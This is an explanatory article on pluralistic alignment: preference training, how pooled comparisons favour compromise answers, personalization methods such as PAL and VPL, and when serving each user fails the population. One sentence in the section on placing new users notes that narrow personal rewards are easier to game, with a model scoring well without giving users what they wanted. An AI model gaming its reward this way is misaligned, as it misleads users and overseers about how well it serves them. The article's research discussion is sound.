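# Serving each user versus covering the whole population in pluralistic alignment

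## What does it mean for a language model to serve a diverse population?

Pluralistic alignment is a field of research on making AI systems work for people whose values and preferences differ. Alignment means getting a system to behave as people intend, and most methods for it treat people as though they were one person, which is harmless when everyone wants the same thing. But a language model with millions of users will constantly get requests on which those users disagree, sometimes about politics or morals and more often about how long an answer should be. Developers can fit the model to each user, or they can ask how well everything they offer, taken together, serves the whole population. Whether these two goals are the same depends a good deal on how developers shape a model's answers.

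### How preference training works

A language model starts as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (roughly, the next word). It continues text but does not yet answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training, describes the three stages that usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers labelled with the one people preferred. It then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. Judgements of taste enter most directly in preference training, which developers still use. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for an open model, found that running preference training before the final reinforcement learning gave better overall results than skipping it.

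Preference data consists of comparisons in which a judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt $x$. The judge need not be human. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preference data for Olmo 3 contained 125,000 pairs built with a heuristic, 125,000 in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the winner and the loser, and 10,000 from longer conversations. It is therefore reasonable to ask whose preferences the data represent.

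In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers next fit a reward model, which gives every answer a single number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects these numbers to the comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward is chosen about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

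The last step trains the language model to earn high reward without moving too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective in a form equivalent to

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained (the "policy"), $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model. (Many papers write $\beta$ for $\lambda$, and some write $\beta$ for its inverse.) The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to the ones it learned from, and because without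 the penalty the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Solve the formula for $r$ and substitute it into the objective, and for each prompt the objective becomes $\lambda\log Z(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best $\pi$ is $\pi^*$. In words, the ideal result of preference training is the starting model, reweighted by the exponential of reward over $\lambda$. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, then at $\lambda = 1$ the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other,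 and at $\lambda = 0.1$ about 22,000 times. Real training only approximates this optimum.

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can run the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \lambda\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it impractical to compute. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. This leaves a formula for the comparisons in terms of the language model alone, and developers can fit the model to the comparisons directly. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), targets the same optimum as RLHF without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still has an implicit reward, contained in the ratio of the new model's probabilities to the old model's. That reward is still one number per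 answer, so DPO has the same problems as any single reward when people disagree.

### Why pooled comparisons yield a compromise

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field up to October 2026, uses the example of a city considering whether to expand its car-free streets. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 50% of people want to expand broadly (A), 30% want to expand with exemptions (B), and 20% want to keep current access (C). We add the assumption that A and C supporters all rank B second, while B supporters split evenly between A and C as their second choice.

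When everyone's comparisons are pooled without recording who made them, the pooled probability that one answer beats another is an average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by group size, as Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *MaxMin-RLHF*. In this example, A and B tie, A beats C 65% of the time, and B beats C 80% of the time. Averaged over its two rivals, B wins 65% of comparisons, A 57.5% and C 27.5%. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 1.08 for B, 0.86 for A and 0 for C, so B gets the highest reward even though only 30% of people put it first.

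Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but never reaches the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently, which no real pipeline has. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write that in practice Borda tends to favour answers that nobody much minds, and can rank bland answers above distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. They add that many pipelines first take a majority vote on each pair of answers, which discards the size of the majority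 and amounts to using Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head victories, instead of Borda.

If the starting model is equally likely to give each answer, the closed-form optimum for the car-free rewards at $\lambda = 1$ is a model that gives B about 47% of the time, A 38% and C 16%. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it gives B 90% of the time and C about once in 50,000. No choice of $\lambda$ recovers the real shares of 50, 30 and 20, because B's higher reward always makes it more likely than A. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives that a small $\lambda$ exaggerates the majority even when there are only two answers and the reward tracks the vote exactly.

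Pooling also loses information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Those users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. Most users gain slightly, but the few who needed the information lose a great deal. A comparison records which answer someone preferred, but not how much it mattered to them. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can produce identical comparison data but differ in which answer would do them more good overall. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states that, as a consequence, the best single policy for a mixed population cannot be learned from anonymous data.

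*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. Even excluding cases where annotators had only slight preferences, they disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a hand-checked sample, differences over length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while mistakes in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement was not about politics either. Reward models handled the divided cases badly. One trained on majority labels for HelpSteer2 scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart where annotators agreed, and still 1.22 points apart where they were divided.

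I would not call the compromise a malfunction, because B is a respectable choice if the city has to adopt one policy. But a language model talks to one person at a time and does not have to tell everyone the same thing.

### Three ways of being pluralistic

*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) separates three things a pluralistic model might do, and most later work uses its terms. The car-free question shows how much the three differ.

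- **Overton pluralism.** One answer presents the whole range of reasonable views. Asked about car-free streets, the model sets out A, B and C with the case for each. (The name comes from the "Overton window" of political science, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.)
- **Steerable pluralism.** The model faithfully takes a view or serves a profile that someone specifies. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it reasons from that priority and sticks to it.
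- **Distributional pluralism.** Over many samples, the model's answers occur in the same proportions as in a given population. Asked a thousand times, it answers A about 500 times, B about 300 and C about 200.

Each approach can fail in a different way. Someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include in an Overton answer, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that choosing badly produces false balance. Steering a model to a broad group label can produce a stereotype of the group. Distributional pluralism repeats views in proportion to their popularity, including harmful ones. Rafailov and colleagues argue, for example, that a model should know about a misconception that half the public holds but should not assert it half the time.

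The three can also conflict. The distributional model matches the city's split of views exactly, but a resident who asks it once gets A with probability one half, whatever that resident thinks, so the answer matches their own view only by chance.

Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim of pluralism must state a human reference (whose views count) as well as an objective. The reference can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. In their example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, with 80% of one group and 20% of the other in favour. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts 50% overall, so accuracy at one level proves little about accuracy at the level below.

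The review treats the individual as a related problem, not a fourth reference, because accurately predicting one user's preferences does not show that a system represents the disagreements among many people. Of the 29 papers that met the review's criteria, the four on Overton pluralism all took a whole population as the reference. None examined whether an answer covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

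### Scoring each user or scoring the set

Chakraborty and colleagues measure what a group loses from pooled training with an "alignment gap". This is the value of the best model for that group minus the value of the pooled model, both measured by the group's own reward. In one experiment on film reviews, a majority wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted brevity. The pooled model wrote very positive text but did not keep it short. The natural remedy is to give each group or person their own model.

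Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, supply notation that makes this precise. A preference profile describes what one user or type of user wants, and they write it as a set of weights $w$ on a fixed list of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_d$. Someone who cares three times as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness has weights 0.75 and 0.25. With the usual KL penalty, the value of a model $\pi$ to that profile is

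$$J_w(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This objective is the same as in ordinary preference training, except that the profile's own reward replaces the pooled one, so the same closed-form optimum applies. The weights can only express trade-offs among qualities that already have a reward, so the formula can't represent a user's preference for anything else.

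**Per-user optimization** means choosing or training the model's behaviour to maximize $J_w$ for each profile separately, and scoring the result only by that profile's preferences.

**Population coverage** means how well a set of answers or models, taken together, serves or represents everyone. Suppose a provider offers a portfolio $P$, a small set of models from which each user gets the one that fits best. The regret of profile $w$ is the gap between the best that the user could have had and the best that the portfolio offers:

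$$\mathrm{regret}_w(P) = \max_{\pi} J_w(\pi) - \max_{\pi\in P} J_w(\pi).$$

Kim and colleagues ask for a portfolio in which every profile has at least one model within a preset tolerance of that profile's optimum. This requirement applies to the portfolio as a whole, so scoring each model separately does not show whether the portfolio meets it.

The car-free streets example shows why. Suppose the city can show residents two statements, and a resident counts as served if at least one matches their first choice. Statement A serves 50% of residents, a paraphrase of A serves the same 50%, and statement B serves 30%. A and its paraphrase have the higher average score, 50% against 40% for A and B, but together they still serve only 50% of residents, while A and B together serve 80%. The share of residents served by the whole set is a set-level metric, meaning a score that can't be calculated by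 averaging the scores of the set's members.

A model can also produce diverse outputs without covering the whole population. It could write a hundred differently worded arguments for A and B and leave out what a fifth of the city thinks.

Per-user optimization and coverage agree when every profile gets its own model, the provider identifies every profile correctly, and what one user receives doesn't affect anyone else. Every regret is then zero, and a portfolio score adds no information. But providers can maintain only a limited number of models, and they usually have to guess a user's profile from little evidence. When those conditions fail, does doing the best for each user still serve the population well?

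## How are models tailored to individual users, and how well does it work?

To do the best for each user, a developer has to know what that user wants. Sometimes users say so ("keep it short"), but often the only evidence is a handful of choices between answers. Preference training can use hundreds of thousands of comparisons, more than almost any single user will supply. So most personalization methods learn as much as possible from everyone's data, which leaves only a little to learn about each user.

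### The main methods

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight approaches. The most direct trains a separate reward model for each person on only that person's comparisons, which should work very well with enough comparisons. An approach that needs fewer resources trains one reward model on everybody's data and puts a user ID in front of each prompt. Personalized RM, a method from 2024, learns an embedding for each user, a list of numbers that the reward model takes as an extra input. During training it predicts each choice twice, once with the user's own embedding and once with a generic one, so it also learns what people have in common.

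Variational preference learning (VPL) computes such a list from behaviour. An encoder network compresses a person's past comparisons into a latent vector, a short numerical summary of their taste. A second network takes the vector, the prompt and an answer, and outputs a reward. For a new user, the encoder computes a vector from their comparisons without any retraining.

Factorized reward models have a simpler structure. They write user $u$'s reward as a weighted sum of shared components:

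$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

The components $\phi_k$ are learned from everyone's data, and only the weights $w_u$ are specific to each user. This is the same weighted sum that Kim and colleagues use for preference profiles, except that nobody decides in advance what the components mean. LoRE and PReF both work this way.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, build on the ideal point model, which dates from 1950. Every answer is a point in a space, every user has a favourite spot $a_u$, and users tend to choose the answer closer to it:

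$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid u) = h\big(\|f(y_2)-f(a_u)\|^2 - \|f(y_1)-f(a_u)\|^2\big).$$

Here $h$ is an increasing function such as the logistic $\sigma$, and $f$ is a learned map, shared by all users, that puts answers close together when people find them similar. PAL learns $K$ prototype points $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and requires each user's point to be a weighted average of them, $a_u = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,p_k$, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. A second version makes the prototypes depend on the prompt, so it can represent someone who wants brevity in a recipe but detail in medical advice.

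Developers can also skip the reward model and put a description of the user, or some of the user's past choices, in the prompt. This method, called in-context learning, usually works better if the system retrieves the past choices most relevant to the current question. Group preference optimization (GPO), an intermediate approach, trains a small extra network on many users to predict a person's preferences from a few examples.

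### Placing a new user

Suppose a factorized model has just two components, thoroughness and brevity, and a new user's weights on them are $w$ and $1-w$. The user sees five pairs of answers, each with one long and one short. In every pair, the long answer scores 2 points higher on thoroughness and the short answer scores 2 points higher on brevity. The user's reward for the long answer is then higher by $2w - 2(1-w) = 4w-2$, and the Bradley–Terry model gives $\sigma(4w-2)$ as the probability that they choose it. If they pick the short answer four times out of five, the best fit sets this probability to 0.2, so $w \approx 0.15$. Five choices are enough to produce an estimate because the components stay frozen and only $w$ has to be fitted.

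Five choices are not enough to produce a good estimate. If the user picks the short answer all five times, the best fit is $w = 0$, which would mean they don't care about thoroughness at all. Someone whose true weight on thoroughness is 0.25 would pick the short answer all five times about a fifth of the time. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes another way to learn personal rewards from little data, warns that a reward fitted only to one user's past feedback may amplify extremes in this way. It adds that such rewards are easier to game, because a model can find answers that score well on a narrow record without giving the user what they wanted. Possible remedies include pulling the estimate towards what most users want and running a shared safety filter over the result.

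PAL places a new user by the same procedure, with $K$ weights to fit. For a simplified version with a linear map, Chen and colleagues prove that the excess error for new users is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. $D$ is the number of dimensions used to represent an answer, $N$ is the number of earlier users and $m$ is the number of comparisons from each user. The first term is the error in the shared parts, and other people's data can reduce it. The second is the error in placing this particular person, and it depends on $K$, which may be very small, and not on $D$, which often runs into the thousands.

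PAL's headline result comes from a dataset of Reddit post summaries in which a majority of users always preferred longer summaries and a minority shorter ones. PAL predicted the choices of users in the training data with 92.8% accuracy, and those of new users with 91.6% after only 10 comparisons each. Ordinary DPO reached 58.9% and 55.4%. P-DPO, an earlier personalized method, matched PAL on known users (about 91%) but fell to 55% on new ones. However, a few comparisons reveal nearly everything about a user's preference when there are only two types of people and one visible difference between them. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that PAL will not generalize to a newcomer who falls outside the range of its prototypes. For example, if someone wants shorter summaries than any prototype favours, no mixture of prototypes can represent them.

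### How accurate are personal rewards?

The Reddit summaries also come with real choices by the people who labelled them. Dong and colleagues looked at the five most active annotators and found that a majority vote agreed with each of them 81–87% of the time. All the methods except retrieval, which did badly, performed about equally well for these annotators, including the one with no personalization. On P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset whose invented users disagree about nearly everything, the gap between methods reached 36%. Personalization can help only to the extent that people disagree with each other and are consistent in what they want.

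Pooling data across users can help. Personalized RM beat separate reward models by up to 6%. For new users, GPO used 30 to 300 comparisons to come close to the accuracy of individual reward models trained on full data, though these users were simulated with existing reward models. On the synthetic datasets, however, tuning a reward model to one user could reduce its scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

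*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these methods with "global" reward models, which ignore who the user is. On simple style preferences in Reddit summaries, PAL (87%) and LoRE (83%) beat the main global model (74%). On PRISM, a dataset of real people's judgements of chatbot answers, every personalized method scored below that model, with between 52.8% and 74.3% against its 77.9%. Those figures use only one test comparison per new user. On the full test set, the global model had a smaller lead, with 64.5% against 62.7% for PReF and 62.5% for PAL, so it is fairer to describe the personalized methods as no better than the global model, rather than much worse. PRISM has about 22 comparisons per training user and 15 per new user, and a real service would probably have closer to that many than thousands.

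Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, designed a harder test. They started with 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with that user's earlier questions and a list of points the user wanted covered. Google's Gemini-3-Flash then wrote one answer that covered the points and another that avoided them. Human raters gave both answers good marks for general quality (about 4.9 and 4.3–4.7 out of 5), but very different marks for personal fit (about 4.9 and 1.5). A reward model has to pick the answer that covers the points, and guessing gets 50%.

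No model passed 76% in any of the three domains. Gemini-3-Flash did best, with 72.4% on arts and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society and culture. VPL scored 58–67% and PAL 49–51%, but Ma and colleagues had to adapt these methods to a dataset with a single question per user, which gives the methods little information about each user.

The 76% score measures how often generally good taste happens to match one user's wishes, not how well models use information about that user. In the main test, the models had no information about the user, because most reward models have never learned to use it. When Ma and colleagues added the user's history to the prompt, accuracy fell. A separate model, trained to turn the history into a list of things the user probably wanted, restored accuracy and often raised it above the original level. With the true list, accuracy was close to perfect.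 So today's models can judge whether an answer suits someone when they are told what that person wants, and the hard part is inferring those wants.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, make the related criticism that earlier reward models reduce people's varied preferences to a small, fixed set of principles. They propose a reward model that reasons in words about what a given user would want.

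### Do users get better answers?

A reward model only ranks answers, so a language model still has to write them. Rezk and colleagues consider fine-tuning a language model for every user too expensive at scale, so they use reward-guided decoding. Their system scores each likely next token by adding its ordinary log-probability to a multiple of the user's reward. How well a reward model ranked answers was a poor predictor of how well it steered the language model. On the Reddit data, the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between a reward model's accuracy and the accuracy of the combined decoding score was only 0.08 to 0.31.

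Their most direct test compared model-written titles for researchers' abstracts with the titles the researchers had chosen. With a 7-billion-parameter model, plain prompting got a word-overlap score (ROUGE-1) of 45.5. Steering by either the global reward or LoRE's personal reward raised it to 46.0, even though the global reward model was 19 points more accurate at ranking titles. Adding retrieved examples of the author's past choices to the prompt gave 48.9. Examples scored lower than reward models at the smallest model size tested but higher from 3 billion parameters upward, which suggests that in-context learning would work better for today's much larger models. However, word overlap with a paper's title is a rather narrow measure of personal fit.

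Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, studied the whole process of personalization with 550 conversations from 50 real users. First, models had to extract lasting facts about a user. They often overgeneralized. For example, after one translation request, a model recorded that the user "is learning French". Next, they had to decide which facts mattered for a new prompt. Human annotators marked around 20% as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%. Finally, the models wrote personalized answers using only facts that most annotators had called relevant. Annotators judged 54.6% of these answers no better than a generic one. Even the best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged only slightly above neutral.

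The researchers then trained reward models to predict the annotators' ratings. The predictions reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3, but the annotators' own ratings correlated with each other at just 0.325. The three hired annotators were also guessing what somebody else would like, and the reward models learned their combined judgement, not any one person's. The study is good evidence that current systems personalize clumsily and that language models overrate the results when they act as judges, but it doesn't show how satisfied the 50 users would have been.

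### Why tailoring depends on everyone else

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks when personalization should work at all, partly because the results of Rezk and colleagues conflict with more favourable ones. The analysis uses the factorized model, in which a learner has to discover both the shared components and each user's weights. Users arrive one at a time and choose among a few answers, and the learner updates its estimates. Its cost in each round is the difference in true reward between the user's best answer and the answer it currently ranks first. (Kang calls the running total "regret", but it is a cost of learning and differs from the regret of a portfolio.)

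If every user weights thoroughness and brevity equally, their choices reveal only the sum of the two components. A learner could then score an answer one point too high on thoroughness and one point too low on brevity, and no choice would expose the mistake. This does no harm while everyone has equal weights, but a user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would get a reward that is off by 0.8. If half the population has those weights and the other half has the reverse, the mistake shows up in everybody's choices and the learner can correct it.

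In general, let $g$ be an error in the components. Its average squared effect on users' rewards is

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[(w_u\cdot g)^2\big] = g^{\top} G\, g, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_u\big[w_u w_u^{\top}\big].$$

If the users' weights point in enough different directions, $G$ has full rank and every error can be detected through at least one user. Kang proves that this is enough for a simple learner that always acts on its current estimate to keep its total regret bounded, however long it runs. The same guarantee holds under a weaker condition, which is that the users' weights span the reward directions in which an error could change some user's best answer. If even this condition fails, every learner in a broad class has total regret that grows at least as fast as $\log T$ over $T$ rounds.

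The second half of the theorem may be weaker than it looks. Kang also assumes a closed and bounded class of continuous reward models, with a minimum gap between each user's best answer and the runner-up. These assumptions seem to exclude the failure case. If two models in the class give all users almost the same rewards, the gap means they must pick the same best answers. Kang's theorem for learning from a fixed dataset also gets its fast rate without mentioning diversity. It may be safer to read the second half as a result about speed. When users are less diverse, a wrong model's predictions differ less from the right one's, and the bound on total cost grows roughly with the inverse square of that difference. The simulations don't settle this, because the online test used a single population with plenty of diversity.

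How well a system can serve one person depends on who else has given it feedback. Data collection can remove the diversity that personalization needs. Chen and colleagues note that when labelling instructions are strict, the data reflect the criteria in the instructions rather than the labellers' own tastes. On Pick-a-Pic, a large set of human choices between generated images, PAL beat the previous best reward model even with $K=1$, meaning without personalization.

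### Who gets the feedback?

Human feedback costs money, so developers often let a language model guess what people would choose and ask real people about only some comparisons. The guesses are better for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, treat the choice of whom to ask as a problem of dividing a budget. They give each person a utility $U_u$, which is one minus the average squared error in that person's labels. A label obtained by asking has no error. They then choose the set of questions $S$ to maximize

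$$J(S) = \sum_u v_u\,h_\rho\big(U_u(S)+\varepsilon\big), \qquad h_\rho(t) = t^{\rho}/\rho,$$

with $h_0(t) = \log t$ and a small constant $\varepsilon$. The weight $v_u$ sets how much person $u$ counts. At $\rho = 1$ and equal weights, this is just mean utility, and lower values of $\rho$ favour people whose labels are currently poor.

Maximizing the mean can leave a group short even when the budget could meet everyone's needs. Suppose Ana and Ben have 10 comparisons each, the budget is 10 questions, and the model's guesses have an average error of 0.4 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. Each question to Ben removes more error, so all 10 go to him, giving utilities of 0.6 for Ana and 1 for Ben. But suppose Ana needs perfect labels, perhaps because she uses the system for something important, while a utility of 0.5 is enough for Ben. Asking Ana all 10 questions would satisfy both of them, but the mean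 would drop from 0.8 to 0.75. Ding and colleagues prove that the shortfall can be almost as large as you like. They also prove that when such needs are jointly feasible, there are group weights for which an allocation that meets them is optimal. In this example, counting Ana's gains a little more than 1.25 times as much as Ben's is enough. Caring more about inequality would not meet Ana's need, since the most equal split asks her four questions and Ben six, which leaves her at 0.76.

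In practice nobody knows the errors before asking. The method, called WAPA, estimates them by comparing the model's guesses with those of several other models. It then repeatedly asks the question with the largest estimated gain, which is approximately

$$\frac{\text{estimated error}}{\text{comparisons per person}} \times v_u \times (U_u+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}.$$

This greedy rule finds the exact optimum for the estimated errors.

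Ding and colleagues tested WAPA mainly on invented personas, with simulated preferences and answers. With a budget of 20% of comparisons, mean utility on the African personas rose from 81.9% to 90.4%, against 85.5% for random questions, and utility for the worst-off tenth rose from 77.1% to 87.5%. Giving priority to a chosen group, together with more aversion to inequality, raised that group's utility by about 4 points across the four main datasets and lowered the mean by at most 0.2 points. After DPO training on the resulting labels, the models achieved 75–86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought. But the priorities had almost no effect after this training. In the two datasets where Ding and colleagues varied them, no measure of utility for the personas in training changed by more than 0.13 points, while WAPA's lead over random questions was at least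 0.37.

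## When does optimizing for each user separately leave the population worse served?

In the labelling example, Ana and Ben competed for a fixed budget. When users don't compete like this, doing what is best for each one can also be best for the population.

### When the two goals agree

Suppose user $u$ gets policy $\pi_u$ and draws a benefit $b_u(\pi_u)$ from it. The two goals agree under four conditions:

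1. The provider can give every profile its own policy.
2. The provider knows every user's profile.
3. Training one user's policy does not change anyone else's.
4. A user's benefit depends only on the answers that user gets.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $\pi_u^*$ be the policy that maximizes $b_u$. The provider can identify it for every user because it knows the profiles, and can supply all these policies at once because there is no limit on their number and no interference between them. Under any other assignment, $b_u(\pi_u) \le b_u(\pi_u^*)$ for every user, so

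$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_u b_u(\pi_u) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_u b_u(\pi_u^*), \qquad \min_u b_u(\pi_u) \le \min_u b_u(\pi_u^*).$$

Separate optimization therefore maximizes both the mean benefit and the benefit of the worst-off user. It also maximizes any other score that never falls when one user gains, so the result holds however much the provider cares about inequality. The result can fail if any of the conditions is dropped.

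### Too few policies to go round

As an illustration, take three profiles, three possible answers and a provider that can keep only two of the answers.

| Answer | Profile A (40%) | Profile B (35%) | Profile C (25%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.715 |
| $x_2$ | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

A provider that optimizes for one profile at a time, starting with the largest, keeps $x_1$ for A and $x_2$ for B. Everyone in A and B gets a benefit of 1 and everyone in C gets 0, so the mean is 0.75 and the minimum is 0. Keeping $x_1$ and $x_3$ instead lowers B's benefit to 0.9 and raises C's to 1, which increases the mean to 0.965 and the minimum to 0.9.

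Answers $x_1$ and $x_2$ please the same people, like statement A and its paraphrase in the car-free streets example. Once $x_1$ is in the set, adding $x_2$ raises the mean by only 0.035, while adding $x_3$ raises it by 0.25. With three answers, every pair can be checked by hand, but larger problems need an algorithm.

Ordinary preference training amounts to choosing a portfolio with one member. Suppose there is also a bland answer that gives everyone 0.6. With only one slot, the provider must choose between the bland answer and $x_1$, which has a higher mean but leaves C with nothing. Pooled rewards would still select $x_1$ here, despite their tendency to favour bland answers, because the bland answer wins about 42% of its comparisons with the other three, while $x_1$ wins about 68%.

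Real data show a similar effect. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 votes from Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. Six models chosen for their joint coverage covered twice as many votes as the top six in the overall ranking. Language accounts for much of the difference. Grok-4, one of the overall top five, ranked last of 52 models among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Arena's data do not identify voters, so the study treated each vote as a separate user. The result is good evidence that top-ranked models overlap in whom they please, but it doesn't show how many people the overlap leaves out.

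### Guessing what a user wants

A provider that doesn't know a user's profile usually combines the user's own choices with a prior, a starting guess based on other people. As an illustration, suppose the population favours detailed answers over brief ones 70% of the time, but one user favours them only 20% of the time. The system has seen five of this user's choices, one of them for detail, and gives the population average the weight of 20 choices. Its estimate is

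$$\frac{20 \times 0.7 + 5 \times 0.2}{20 + 5} = 0.6.$$

The system therefore treats the user as part of the majority and sends detailed answers, which is wrong four times out of five. Dong and colleagues would call this person a minority user, someone whose choices a majority vote predicts less than half the time. At the same rate, the estimate would fall below 0.5 only after 14 choices, which is nearly all that the PRISM dataset has for a typical new user.

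Pulling estimates towards the average guards against extreme guesses, but a prior worth 20 choices suits a population in which about two-thirds of users lie between 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose instead there are two types of user: five-sixths favour detail 80% of the time and one-sixth favour it 20% of the time. The average is still 0.7. Choosing detail once in five is 64 times as likely for a minority user as for a majority user. Majority users are five times as common, so the odds are about 13 to 1 that this user belongs to the minority. The same five choices now place the user correctly because the system has more information about other users.

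With no personal data, the pooled figure of 0.7 is off by 0.1 for the majority and by 0.5 for the minority. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a pooled figure is always off for both groups when they disagree, and that the minority's error grows as the majority does. This is because each group's error equals the gap between the two groups times the other group's share of the population.

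Borrowing from other users can thus help or hurt, depending on whether the new user resembles them. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) tested CODuel, a method that learns each user's preferences separately until a gate lets it borrow from earlier users. Among the last quarter of users to arrive, borrowing cut the excess loss from learning a person's taste by 27–31%. It helped most when users formed a few distinct types and least when their tastes varied continuously. On simulated users with no shared patterns, the same method without its gate raised the excess loss by 13%.

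Minorities are not always served worse. Zhang and colleagues tested their P-GenRM reward model on PRISM, where their method had sorted users into some large groups and many small ones. Accuracy was 65.2% with every group weighted equally and 65.3% with every comparison weighted equally, so the model was about as accurate for small groups as for large ones. However, the method created the groups, so this test would not reveal a user it had put in the wrong one.

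Systems that choose what to show people can also make wrong guesses that never get corrected. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses recommender systems that fill in missing ratings with the simplest pattern consistent with the known ones. If few people share a taste and the system has not explored the items they like, that pattern may give those items ratings of zero. The system then doesn't show them, so it never collects the ratings that would correct the mistake.

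Users may even choose to stay misunderstood, because explaining yourself takes effort. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model a user who sends an AI a noisy message $s$ about their taste. The message stands for everything the user does to steer the output, including prompts, corrections and edits, and a clearer one costs more effort. If tastes in the population have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_p^2$, and the message has noise variance $\sigma_s^2$, the best output the AI can produce is

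$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_s^2}\,s + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_s^2}\,\mu.$$

This is the same kind of average as in the example of the 20 prior choices. If tastes have mean 0 and variance 1, a user with taste 2 whose message has noise variance 1 gets an output of 1 on average.

In this model, people with common tastes send no message and accept the default output. People with less common tastes explain what they want, and those with the rarest tastes find it easier to work without AI. Output ends up furthest from the tastes of people who are just ordinary enough to settle for the default. Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, outputs vary less than tastes do, even though the AI has exact information about the population's tastes and each user chooses what is best for them.

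In the same model, an AI trained to slightly over-represent unusual tastes can also raise the population's overall welfare. A likely reason is that ordinary users send no message, so those who do are more unusual than the population as a whole. Taste has only one dimension in this model, but a real user may be ordinary in most respects and unusual in one.

### Training that spills over

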